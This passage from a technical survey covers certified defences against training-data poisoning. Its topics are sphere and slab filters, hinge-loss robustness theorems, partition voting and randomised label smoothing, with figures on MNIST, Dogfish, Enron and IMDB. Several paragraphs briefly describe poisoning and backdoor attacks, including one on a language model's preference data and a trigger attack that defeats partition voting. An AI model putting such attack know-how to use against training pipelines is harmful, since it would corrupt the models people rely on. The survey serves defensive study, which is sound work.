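For Dogfish with ρR = 1, this is about 0.001, so the small number of rounds limits the algorithm's guarantee, not the certificate itself.

On text data, allowing fractional word counts also inflates U*, much as loose big-M constants inflate the limits from exact solvers. Approximate integer solutions and rounding reduce A, which widens the gap from the other side. Koh and colleagues confirm that the 2017 attack does worse on Enron without their improved rounding, so at least some of the gap between U* and A on that dataset came from the attack.

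### Errors in the other direction

Two approximations can make the certificate too low, which is more serious than making it too high. One is to ignore the clean points that the filter discards. With a fixed filter, a designer can avoid this by computing U on the clean points that pass, still dividing by n, and counting every discarded clean point as an error. This gives a valid upper bound on the clean training error. The correction adds 0.05 to the bound if the filter discards 5% of the clean data, and 0.30 if it discards 30%, at which point the certificate is of little use.

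The other approximation uses training loss in place of test loss. This can fail badly on Dogfish, which Suya and colleagues attacked without a filter, measuring both training and test error on clean images.

| Poison | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% (about 2 images) | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 20.5% |
| 3% | 6.5% | 31.8% |

A certificate that correctly bounded training error at 7% would not have covered most of the damage in the last row. This helps explain why the 8.7% given earlier for Dogfish is much lower. Suya and colleagues take training error into account in their main results because they do not think test error alone reflects the risk on new images.

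The 2017 certificate for Dogfish may be safer than this table suggests. The attacker knew the 600 test images and could tailor the attack to them, whereas the certificate concerns fresh images. The defender also had no filter and used a regularisation strength λ of 0.09. Koh and colleagues used validation to choose 1.10 for the same dataset, and stronger regularisation keeps training and test loss closer together. Still, a designer should measure the gap between the two losses before relying on the certificate.

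Overfitting seems to matter less on Enron. Koh and colleagues varied the defender's regularisation strength λ from 0.009 to 0.9 while the attacker assumed it was 0.09. If the attacks worked through overfitting, more regularisation should have weakened them, but test error generally rose against the sphere defence.

### Which sources matter most

| Source of error | Effect | Images, 30% poison | Text, 3% poison | Remedy |
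|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional documents | raises U* | none | probably the largest | tighter relaxation |
| Poor solver or rounding | lowers A | none | substantial | better attack |
| Too few rounds | raises U*, lowers A | small | not measured | more rounds, burn-in |
| Poison's own loss | raises M | almost none | probably substantial | direct bound on clean loss |
| Hinge loss above error | raises the bound on errors | the largest | not measured | direct bound on errors |
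| Discarded clean points | may make U* too low | not measured | not measured | count them as errors |
| Training and test loss differ | may make U* too low | a concern for Dogfish | less of a concern for Enron | more data, more regularisation |

The ranking of the approximations is fairly secure for the image datasets. At 30% poison, U* and A nearly coincide and the model fits the poison, which leaves little besides the hinge loss to explain why the certificates are 0.07 and 0.10 when measured errors are at most 4%. The other possibility is that an untried attack would cause more errors.

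For text, ranking the relaxation to fractional documents as the main cause of looseness is a judgement. The gap between U* and A is large, and the relaxation allows points far more harmful than any real document, but no experiment separates its effect from that of the weak attack. Recomputing U* with only the constraint modified would separate them. If U* fell close to A, the relaxation was the main cause. Even then, U* would still differ from the error rate, because it includes the poison's own loss and measures hinge loss instead of errors.

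### Bounding the damage directly

Removing those last two terms requires a proof that works directly with the clean examples instead of M, as the two-centroid example shows. Suppose an attack made the defender learn a model that gives the clean examples a margin below 1. Every clean example would then pull the weights in the direction y·x = (2, 0). For any poisoned point inside the sphere, y·x lies within 1.5 of (2, 0), so its pull is at most 49 degrees from the horizontal. The combined pull is also within 49 degrees of the horizontal, and the best model within the cap has length 1 and points in the same direction as that pull. Its first weight is at least 0.66, which gives the clean examples a margin of at least 1.32 and contradicts the assumption. So no attack, whatever its size, can raise the clean loss above zero, even though M grows without limit as 0.5ε.

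Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, proves a general result in this way. The argument uses the conditions for a minimum and not the value of the loss, which may be large on many examples. It assumes vectors of length at most 1 and clean classes that a linear model can separate by a distance γ. It also assumes that clean examples are not isolated: in every direction, all but a fraction β of them have a similar margin to at least a fraction ρ of the others. If the model misclassified one such example, its many neighbours would also have small margins and would pull the weights towards a better model. The poison has to balance that pull. For arbitrary poisoned points, the theorem guarantees an error of at most β on clean data whenever

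ε < ργ/2

With γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, this allows 1% poison. The error can be far smaller than ε, but a bound that includes the poison's own loss is unlikely to show this.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet because clean examples that violate the margin count as corruption. If 12% of IMDB reviews did so, ργ would have to exceed 0.27 before the attacker added anything. The theorem also limits only the strength of the poison's pull, not its direction, which the sphere restricts in the example. Some assumption about the data is unavoidable, however. Talwar cites a result by Long and Servedio that, in the worst case, minimising any convex loss tolerates corruption only up to the order of the target error times the margin. For a target error of 5% and a margin of 0.1, that is 0.5%, up to a constant.

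*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) instead uses an integer program to find the linear classifier that gives one test point a chosen label with the fewest mistakes on the training set. This is slow on large datasets, so the method splits the data into parts, finds the minimum number of mistakes for each and adds them up. The sum is a valid lower bound on the minimum for the full dataset, because any single classifier makes at least the minimum number of mistakes on each part. This avoids the hinge loss but covers only one prediction at a time, not overall damage.

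The program of Sosnin and colleagues covers overall damage. It counts test errors, so its bound excludes the poison's own loss and the amount by which hinge loss exceeds error. Even if the solver stops early, this bound is at least as tight as the one from the relaxation that supplied the program's constants. Problem size remains the obstacle, because even the smallest attack in the table of rounds adds 54 points, each with 2,048 free features.

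## Why some datasets can be protected and others cannot

A certificate can be high because the approximations are loose or because an attacker really can ruin the classifier. On Enron, the attacks of Koh and colleagues showed that the danger is real. On MNIST-1-7, the best known attack does little damage even without a filter, although the computed bound is more than five times as high. Suya and colleagues looked for properties of the data that could explain this difference.

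### The best possible attack

Suya and colleagues define an optimal attack as the set of at most εn points in F that gives the trained model the highest error rate on fresh data. If the defender uses no filter, F contains every valid input, such as all images with brightnesses between 0 and 1. They also define an optimal attack for the distribution that the training set comes from. The error rates under the two attacks converge as the training set grows, if the loss is strongly convex and small changes in the weights change the error rate only slightly.

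The worst-case error provably cannot fall as ε rises if F contains all the clean data. An attacker who can add more examples can add them in the proportions that the training set already has, which leaves the model unchanged. On Enron, several leading attacks did worse with more poison, so they cannot have been optimal.

The study solves the attacker's problem exactly for one simple case. Each example has a single feature, the two classes are equally common, and the feature's values in each class follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. The attacker can place points anywhere between −u and u. The classifier can move its boundary, but its weight must be +1 or −1, which determines which side counts as positive. An optimal attack then places points labelled positive only at −u and points labelled negative only at u.

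The attack either shifts the boundary or reverses the classifier. Suppose the class centres are −2 and 2 and the standard deviation is 1. Reversing the classifier raises the average clean loss from 0.083 to 3.000. The poisoned points have an average loss of 1 + u before the reversal and zero afterwards. To reverse the classifier, the attacker therefore needs ε(1 + u) to be at least 2.917. The table applies the same calculation to other cases with ε = 0.03.

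| Distance between centres | Standard deviation | Clean error | u needed to reverse the classifier | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.3% | 96 | 97.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 15.9% | 88 | 84.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 30.9% | 27 | 69.1% |

If u is too small for a reversal, the best attack has almost no effect. In the first row, it shifts the boundary by 0.12 and raises the error from 2.28% to 2.36%.

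The sudden jump is partly an artefact of fixing the size of the weight. When the researchers let the size vary in simulations, distant poison made the weight shrink, and the error rose gradually with u, faster for classes with more spread. They have no proof for this more realistic case.

### Separation, spread and room for the attacker

Real data have many features, so Suya and colleagues project everything onto the weights θ of a classifier and measure three quantities:

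Sep = |θᵀμ₊ − θᵀμ₋|

SD = √(p₊·Var₊(θᵀx) + p₋·Var₋(θᵀx))

Size = (largest θᵀx in F) − (smallest θᵀx in F)

Sep is the projected distance between the class centroids. SD is the spread within the classes, where p₊ and p₋ are the class proportions and Var₊ and Var₋ are the variances within each class. Size measures how much room the attacker has.

Let θ_c be the model trained on clean data. For the hinge loss, the study's general upper bound is

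worst-case error ≤ L(θ_c) + ε·(1 + Size)

This is a cruder version of U(θ). If the decision boundary passes through F, a feasible point can be at most Size from it on the wrong side, so its loss can be at most 1 + Size. The first term is small when the classes are compact and far apart, and the second is small when the feasible set is small.

In the example with centroids (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the model (0.5, 0) has zero loss on the clean data. Suppose the defender uses no filter, but valid features must lie between −4 and 4. Then Size is 0.5 × 8 = 4, and with ε = 0.03 the bound is 0.03 × 5 = 0.15. The worst point is (−4, 0) with the label +1, which has a loss of 3, so U(θ) is only 0.03 × 3 = 0.09.

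A sphere defence with radius 1.5 reduces U(θ) to 0.0225, but the general bound falls only to 0.135. The general bound depends on the spheres' combined size, regardless of labels, and together they still stretch from −3.5 to 3.5. The bound can therefore fail to reflect much of the benefit of a filter that removes mislabelled points.

### Seven datasets with 3% poison

Suya and colleagues ran the influence, optimality-condition, min-max and model-targeted attacks against support vector machines with no filter. The table gives the largest rise in error for each dataset. It uses ratios of Sep, SD and Size because doubling all the weights doubles all three without changing any prediction.

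| Dataset | Clean error | Rise in error, points | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

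Different attacks mostly did similar damage to the same dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets. Clean accuracy does not predict this damage. Removing the 3% of emails closest to the boundary cut Enron's clean error to 0.2% but left the dataset just as vulnerable. The Enron figures may be somewhat high for real email, because the attacks were constrained to a range for each word count, which by itself allows fractional counts.

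Both ratios separate the datasets into three groups: the top three rows, the next two and Enron. They are less reliable within the groups. Adult scores highest on both ratios but is not the hardest to poison, and Sep/SD ranks Dogfish as safer than MNIST 4–9. For logistic regression, Sep/SD is lower for Adult than for Dogfish, although poisoning raised Adult's error by 2.5 points and Dogfish's by 6.8.

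The result for Adult also depends on which test examples are included. The table uses only those that the clean model classifies correctly. Including all test examples lowers Adult's Sep/SD from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's. The researchers argue that the restriction suits a measure of new errors, which is reasonable, but with only seven datasets it affects how convincing the pattern looks.

The first of two experiments on MNIST 1–7 tested for causation by letting the attacker use impossible pixels, with brightnesses up to 10 instead of 1. Sep/SD stayed the same, Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.02, and the rise in error grew steadily from 2.4 to 15.6 points. Giving the attacker more room therefore causes more damage. Room probably isn't the whole explanation, because Enron has a similar Sep/Size but twice the damage.

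In the second experiment, the researchers replaced easy images with copies of borderline ones. Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55, and the rise in error grew to 8.1 points. But Sep/Size also fell by about half, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of separation.

Resistance to poisoning on pairs of digits does not carry over to classifying all ten. In Koh and colleagues' ten-digit test, 3% poisoned data raised a support vector machine's error from 7.4% to 15.4%, even with filters. An attacker can concentrate on the weakest pair of digits, for which Sep/SD is only 2.23.

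These ratios measure vulnerability indirectly and do not predict the size of the damage. An exact measure may be impractical to compute. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* considers the related problem of finding how many training labels an attacker must change to alter one test prediction, and proves that it is NP-complete even for linear classifiers.

Low average damage also does not rule out a backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier with high probability. The attacker needs only broad facts about the data, such as their maximum length and the size of the training set. It is an open question whether such an example could also evade an outlier filter.

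### Better features and tighter filters

A defender can try to increase separation by choosing better features. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from neural networks of varying quality. Deeper networks and longer training increased both ratios and reduced the rise in error caused by poisoning. The correlation between each ratio and the rise in error was −0.98.

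Those networks' own training had already included trucks and ships. Excluding both classes weakened the correlation to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size, but longer training still helped.

A filter instead reduces the attacker's room. The next table shows the effect of combining the sphere and slab defences.

| Dataset and poison | Rise in error, no filter | Rise in error, filter | Sep/Size, no filter | Sep/Size, filter |
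|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7, 10% | 7.7 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Dogfish, 3% | 8.7 | 4.3 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Enron, 3% | 31.9 | 25.6 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On MNIST 1–7, the filter removed most of the damage but raised the clean error from 1.2% to 2.4%. On Enron, it increased Sep/Size elevenfold, to about the level of filtered Dogfish, but poison still added 25.6 points of error. Sep/SD stayed at 1.18 because the filter did not move the two classes apart. This suggests that Enron's main weakness is poor separation, which no filter threshold can fix.

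### Irrelevant features and the sphere

Steinhardt and colleagues attribute IMDB's vulnerability to poisoning to its many features, most of which are irrelevant. Irrelevant features enlarge the feasible set without increasing the distance between the classes.

To apply the closed-form loss for the sphere to an example with d features, suppose the class centroids are (2, 0, …, 0) and (−2, 0, …, 0), and every feature has standard deviation 1 around its class average. A typical example lies about √d from its centroid, so a sphere that keeps even half the clean data needs a radius of roughly √d. This radius grows with the number of features, but the centroids stay 4 apart.

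For the model (0.5, 0, …, 0), the centroids have a margin of 1, so the worst loss under the sphere alone is 1 − 1 + 0.5√d = 0.5√d. A slab that allows a displacement of 2 keeps about 95% of clean examples and limits the loss to 1 for any d.

| Features | Sphere radius | Worst loss of (0.5, 0, …), sphere | Worst loss of (0.5, 0, …), both filters | Worst loss of (0.5, −0.5, 0, …), both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
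| 100 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 784 | 28 | 14 | 1 | 15.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 51.0 |

With 784 features and 3% poison, a worst-case loss of 14 adds 0.42 to U(θ). The slab defence reduces that increase to 0.03, but only for a model whose weights lie entirely along the line between the centroids.

Useful models often need directions that the slab does not limit. Suppose the same random disturbance shifts the first two features. Subtracting the second from the first cancels it, so the model (0.5, −0.5, 0, …) gives every clean example a margin of exactly 1. But the second feature has the same average in both classes, so the slab does not limit it, and the attacker can use nearly the whole radius of the sphere in that direction, as the last column shows. A defender could ignore the second feature, but the classifier would then misclassify 2.3% of clean examples instead of none. A text classifier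 that relies on thousands of words would presumably lose much more accuracy.

With word counts, the radius depends mainly on document length, because most words in a large vocabulary are absent from any one document. A larger vocabulary therefore gives the attacker more directions in which to place poisoned points, but doesn't let them place those points farther from the centre.

### When a filter can stop an online attacker

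*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* identifies conditions under which a fixed filter makes an attack impossible. In its setting, the learner updates a logistic-loss classifier after each example, and the attacker wants the final weights to match a chosen target.

Each accepted example adds a positive multiple of y·x to the weights. In the two-centroid example, suppose the learner's weights are (0.5, 0) and the attacker's target is (−0.5, 0), so the attacker must lower the first weight. With a sphere of radius 1.5, the first coordinate of y·x is at least 0.5 for every feasible point, so every poisoned example raises that weight and the attacker cannot reach the target with any number of them. With a radius of 2.5, the attacker can submit (−0.5, 0) with the label +1, which lowers the weight each time.

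More generally, the attack is easy when the sphere around either centroid contains the origin, because the number of poisoned examples needed then grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. A slab that contains the origin is equally weak, as is any filter that only limits the length of x. If neither slab contains the origin, the attacker cannot push the weights backwards along the line between the centroids, but may still be able to reach targets in other directions.

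The number of features also affects whether a dataset can be protected. With 784 features, the spheres need a radius of 28, so if the centroids are only 2 units from the origin, both spheres contain the origin. The slab's threshold does not have to grow with the number of features.

The experiments are consistent with this. The slab was the strongest of three filters and could block the attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean data. The sphere did better than a simple length limit on three datasets but not on IMDB. When 10% of the incoming examples were poisoned, IMDB also had the highest error, even after it was reduced to 100 features, compared with 784 for MNIST. So IMDB's film reviews cannot be hard to protect only because they have many features.

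Two constructed examples in the same paper show how much the attacker's success depends on the learning task. In both, the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, and the filter limits only the length of the feature vector x. In the first task, the single feature is always 1 or −1 and equals the label, and the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of clean examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features, and each clean example has only one nonzero feature. A poisoned example can therefore change many weights at once, while each clean example gives the learner information about only one. The attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples, with probability above 0.99.

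### When the hinge loss resists poison without a filter

The fraction of arbitrary poison that Talwar's theorem allows is proportional to the margin. If the attacker can only flip labels, training with the hinge loss can tolerate a constant fraction of flipped labels, provided the classes are mixtures of a few suitable bell-shaped clusters and the margin is large enough.

The difference depends on how closely the poisoned points' pulls on the weights align. Ten thousand arbitrary points of length 1 can all pull in the same direction, with a combined strength of 10,000. Mislabelled clean examples point in many directions, so with 784 features their combined pull in any one direction is on the order of 10,000/√784, or about 360, before constants and logarithmic factors. Extra features help the defender in this second case because the attacker cannot choose where the points lie.

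A designer can partly check the theorem's conditions. The proof requires clean examples to have close neighbours in the direction of the trained model's weights, but not in other directions. Talwar notes that, with a clean validation set, this is easier to test than a condition on every direction.

*Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) extends the constant tolerance to arbitrary poison. The method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted data do not vary too much in any direction, then minimises the weighted hinge loss. The weights prevent a small group of distant points from having a large combined influence on the classifier.

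The constant is 2⁻³², so the theorem tolerates about one poisoned example in 4.3 billion. For 784 features and a target error of 5% with 95% confidence, it requires about 5 trillion training examples. If each class forms a single cluster, every clean example must lie at least 59 standard deviations from the boundary. The centres of the two MNIST 1–7 classes are only about 3 standard deviations from the midpoint between them. Shen made little effort to improve the constants, but states that this approach cannot bring the tolerated fraction close to one half.

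*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) studies classifiers that use only a few features, which suits data where most features are irrelevant. It requires clean examples to have neighbours only along a restricted set of directions. The noise rate it provably tolerates is still 2⁻³².

Some datasets are hard to protect partly because a filter that checks only variances cannot detect poison hidden among rare but genuine examples (Li, 2026, *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*). Suppose 2% of the data are genuine points 10 standard deviations from the centre, and the attacker adds another 1% in the same places. The poison contributes no more variance than ordinary data may have, yet all of it can pull the trained model in the same direction.

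If poison makes up a fraction η of the training set, its remaining pull can be of order √η, which is 0.1 in this example. Checking fourth powers as well reduces the order to η^(3/4), or about 0.03. Higher powers improve the exponent further but increase the running time and the constant in the bound. These limits apply to filters that rely on such averages, not to every possible defence.

Li also proves a limit on every learner. Suppose 3% of clean examples form a separate cluster, and the attacker adds the same number of copies with the opposite label. Nobody can tell from the data which labels are genuine, so in the worst case even the best learner misclassifies half the cluster. For some datasets with a clear margin, therefore, no learner can guarantee an error below ε/2, which is 1.5% in this example. Talwar's theorem can guarantee a lower error only because it excludes such isolated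 clusters.

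## Guarantees from voting ensembles and added noise

The sphere and slab bounds depend on where a poisoned point can lie, and theorems such as Talwar's depend on how the clean data are spread. Partition voting and randomised smoothing can work without either assumption. Both predict the majority result of many training runs, real or calculated, so a few poisoned points cannot overturn a large majority.

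### Partition voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k parts, trains one model on each and returns the class with the most votes. A hash function assigns each example to a part using only that example's content (for images, the sum of the pixel values). Adding or removing an example therefore doesn't move any of the others, so it changes at most one vote.

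Suppose 100 models vote 62 to 38. Each added or removed example can at worst turn one vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After 11 such changes the vote is still at least 51 to 49, whatever the examples contain. A twelfth change can produce a tie, in which case the prediction stands only if the tie-breaking rule favours the original winner.

Altering an example can do more harm than adding or removing one, because the new content may move the example to a different part. The alteration then counts as one removal and one insertion and can change two votes. In the same vote, the guarantee covers only 5 altered examples, or 6 with a favourable tie rule. The guarantee returns to 11 or 12 if every example stays in its part when altered. Levine and Feizi ensure this for label flips by sorting the images without using their labels and assigning them to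 the parts in turn.

Training also has to be deterministic. If the same data could produce different models, votes might change in parts that contain no poison. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each part before training and fix the random seeds.

Their main results from 2020 are below. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

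| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy without poison | Certified insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |

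With k models, no certificate can exceed k/2, even if the vote is unanimous. Adding models raises this limit but leaves each one with less training data. On MNIST, the extra models helped a little. On CIFAR-10, the average model's accuracy fell from 56% to 35% when the number of models rose from 50 to 250, and the certificates shrank.

The ceiling also limits the fraction of poison. If each model needs 50 examples, the method can certify at most one poisoned point per 100 training examples, however large the dataset is. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can do much better. Under the conjecture, if a task takes 50 examples to learn and the defender has 60,000, the tolerable number of poisoned points is on the order of 60,000/50, or 1,200. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is optimal up to a constant factor.

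The certificates are larger when the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images and needs labels only for its own part of the data. Levine and Feizi certified half the test images against 645 label flips on MNIST and 392 on CIFAR-10. On the 1s and 7s of MNIST, a specialised version had 95.5% accuracy, and every correct prediction was safe against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. This guarantee does not hold if the attacker can also add images.

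Guarantees based only on vote counts assume that one poisoned point always changes a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that knowledge of the individual models can strengthen these guarantees. If 12 votes must change to tie a vote of 62 to 38, and each change takes at least three label flips, the attacker needs at least 36 flips instead of 12.

The same method works for data with more structure than a list of examples, such as networks. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) assigns each link in a network to a part by hashing the features of the two nodes it joins, so an altered link still affects only a limited number of votes.

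*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* describes its voting certificates for language models as rigorous but conservative, and tests an ensemble of 20 models against an actual attack on 10% of the preference data. With OLMo-1B at a low sampling temperature, the attack succeeded 9% to 36% of the time against a single model, depending on the target, and at most 1.6% of the time against the ensemble. A vote among 20 models can certify at most 10 insertions, so the certificate does not cover an attack that reaches every model's part of the data.

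The guarantee from partition voting does not cover an attacker who also adds a trigger to the test input. *PECAN* (2023) reports a backdoor attack of this kind that breaks the defence.

### Flipping labels at random

Randomised smoothing trains a model on each of many noisy copies of the training data and returns the models' most common prediction. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) applies it to linear classifiers by flipping each training label with probability q. The attacker may flip r labels before this noise is added. Since every noisy copy contains random flips, the attack changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, and a prediction with a large enough majority is guaranteed to remain the most common.

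Let p be the probability that training on a noisy copy gives the winning label. For two classes, the prediction is safe if

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q)·log(q/(1 − q))]

With p = 0.99, this allows 4 flips at q = 0.3, 19 at q = 0.4 and 80 at q = 0.45. More noise hides more of the attack, but it makes the training labels less informative, so p falls. A more exact calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same p.

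Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training thousands of models by using least-squares classification. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the prediction depends on whether a weighted sum of the training labels exceeds 1/2, and the weights depend only on the features. Randomly flipping the labels makes the terms of this sum random and independent, so the Chernoff inequality, a standard bound on such sums, limits the probability that the sum crosses 1/2. The certificate therefore has no sampling error.

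They tested three of the datasets that Steinhardt and colleagues used, though with different features. For IMDB, they averaged word vectors instead of counting words. The table gives the highest certified accuracy across the noise levels they tried. The last column shows an undefended network's accuracy under their own attack, which could choose different flips for each test image.

| Dataset | Label flips | Share of training set | Certified accuracy | Undefended network |
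|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 100 | 0.8% | 89.2% | 91.6% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 500 | 3.8% | 74.7% | 46.7% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 1,000 | 7.7% | 66.7% | 15.0% |
| Dogfish | 25 | 1.4% | 80.8% | 0.5% |
| Dogfish | 50 | 2.8% | 71.5% | 0% |
| Dogfish | 100 | 5.6% | 51.7% | 0% |
| IMDB | 100 | 0.4% | 53.9% | not tested |
| IMDB | 300 | 1.2% | 44.1% | not tested |

The last figure is worse than that of a classifier that always gives the same answer, which is immune to poison and right half the time on IMDB. Like Steinhardt and colleagues, Rosenfeld and colleagues blame irrelevant words, and they expect better features to help considerably.

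The Dogfish results use almost no noise. At q = 0.0001, a copy of the 1,800 labels contains 0.18 flips on average. At this noise level, the formula above certifies 50 flips only if the losing label's probability is below about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Sampling cannot establish a probability this small, but the Chernoff bound can if it is computed with high enough precision.

These certificates are fairly tight. When Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own classifier on MNIST-1-7, its remaining accuracy was less than 10 percentage points above the certified accuracy.

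### Combining subsampling with noise

Rosenfeld (2020) points out in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that other types of noise can certify against other types of poisoning. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) combine several types in one calculation. Their attacker can replace up to m of the n training examples but cannot insert or delete any. Separate limits apply to how far the attacker can shift each example's features, whether it can change the label, and how far it can move the test input.

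The defender draws b training examples at random with replacement, adds noise to their features and labels, trains a model and applies it to a noisy copy of the test input. The defender repeats this many times to estimate how often the models predict each class. Any of the noise steps can be left out.

With subsampling alone, poison matters only if the sample contains some of it, which happens with probability

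D = 1 − (1 − m/n)^b

No class's probability can change by more than D, so the prediction stays the same if the winning class leads by more than 2D. With two classes, this means the winning class has more than 50% + D of the votes.

Feature noise reduces D because it partly hides the change even when the sample contains poison. Suppose the attacker can move each replaced image by a distance of 1, equivalent to turning one black pixel white, without changing its label. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to every pixel. For b = 30, a simplified version of Rose and Oprea's calculation gives these thresholds:

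| Replaced examples | Majority needed, subsampling alone | Majority needed, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.0% | 60.5% |
| 2% | 95.5% | 69.3% |
| 3.5% | no majority is enough | 80.0% |

The noisy models are less accurate, so they may not reach these lower thresholds. Rose and Oprea found that subsampling alone always gave higher accuracy when there was no poison. Label noise reduced accuracy especially sharply, and it improved on plain subsampling only for the two-class datasets. On MNIST-1-7, samples of 30 images with strong feature noise and 10% of labels flipped gave some certificates against replacing up to 3.5% of the training set, or about 455 images.

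The benefit of feature noise shrinks quickly as the attacker can make larger changes. On the full MNIST dataset, feature noise helped substantially when the attacker could move each image by a distance of 1, but at a distance of 2 the certificates were barely better than those for arbitrary changes. Rose and Oprea recommend subsampling without feature noise if the attacker can alter examples freely.

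The framework also covers triggers in the test input. On MNIST-1-7 with 2% poison, it certified more than 45% of test images, while an earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set certified nothing useful beyond 0.5% poison. However, a classifier that always predicts the same digit would be immune to the attack and right about half the time.

Adding noise to the test input alone can give partition voting similar protection. If poison reaches r of the k models and the trigger can shift the noisy predictions of a clean model by at most τ, the total shift is at most r/k + (1 − r/k)τ. With 10 poisoned models out of 100 and τ = 0.2, the bound is 0.28. The defender can use this result without retraining the models. Rose and Oprea credit it to Saxena and colleagues.

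### Comparison with the sphere and slab bounds

| | Sphere and slab bound | Partition voting | Random label flips | Subsampling with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | average loss | one prediction | one prediction | one prediction |
| Attacker | adds points inside the filter | adds or removes any points | flips labels | replaces points, within chosen limits |
| Unit of attack | fraction of clean data | number of points | number of labels | number of points |
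| Certainty | approximate | certain | certain | 99.9% confidence |
| Clean training data needed | yes | no | no | no |
| Models trained | one | 50 to 3,000 in the table above | one least-squares fit | 1,000 or 10,000 |

Rosenfeld and colleagues use loan and parole decisions to argue for guarantees on single predictions. A limit on average error still allows some people to be misclassified and doesn't identify them. With a separate certificate for each prediction, each person can learn how much poison it would take to change their result. That result may still be wrong, because if the model trained on clean data makes a wrong prediction, the certificate only guarantees that a smaller amount of poison won't change it.

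Certificates for single predictions also limit the error on a test set. On Dogfish, predictions for 71.5% of test images were correct and certified against 50 flips, so no attack with 50 flips can raise the error above 28.5%. The true worst case may be lower, because an attacker must choose one set of flips for the whole test set. Steinhardt and colleagues bounded the error on Dogfish at 10% with 540 added images, but their bound assumes an oracle filter and a different attacker.

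Unlike that design-stage bound, voting certificates apply to the training set the defender has. If that set differs from the clean one by no more insertions and deletions than the certificate allows, training on the clean set would have given the same prediction. Levine and Feizi's method requires no assumption about the data distribution and works with deep networks, whereas the 2017 bound requires a convex loss.

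Accuracy loss is harder to compare because the experiments use different models and features. On MNIST-1-7, Suya and colleagues found that the sphere and slab defences raised the clean error from 1.2% to 2.4%. The defence that randomly flips labels had an accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. Partition voting lost little accuracy on MNIST but a great deal on CIFAR-10.

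The computation needed to train an ensemble depends on the number of models and the size of the parts into which the training data is split. Levine and Feizi's 1,200 MNIST models took about 20 seconds each, or under seven hours in total on one graphics processor. Rose and Oprea train up to 10,000 models and list this as a limitation of their method. Sosnin and colleagues describe ensembles as strong but computationally demanding, and suggest combining them with their own relaxations of gradient training.

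A certificate stated as a number of points suits an attacker who can plant a fixed number of examples, as in the work on language-model backdoors, but it is much less useful against one who controls a fixed fraction of a large dataset. On IMDB, 3% is 750 reviews. To certify even one prediction against 750 insertions, partition voting would need at least 1,500 models, each trained on about 17 reviews, and nearly all of them would have to agree. To certify a prediction when the attacker replaces 3% of the reviews, subsampling alone can train each model on at most 22 reviews. Rosenfeld and colleagues' IMDB results stop at 300 flips. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the number of flips grows, so at 750 flips it would be at most 44% for the noise levels they tested.

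Poisoning MNIST-1-7 at 30% adds 3,902 images. To certify a prediction against that many, partition voting would need at least 7,804 models, each trained on fewer than two clean images on average. The 2017 bound covers the same amount of poison with a single model, if the filter is fixed and the bound's approximations hold.
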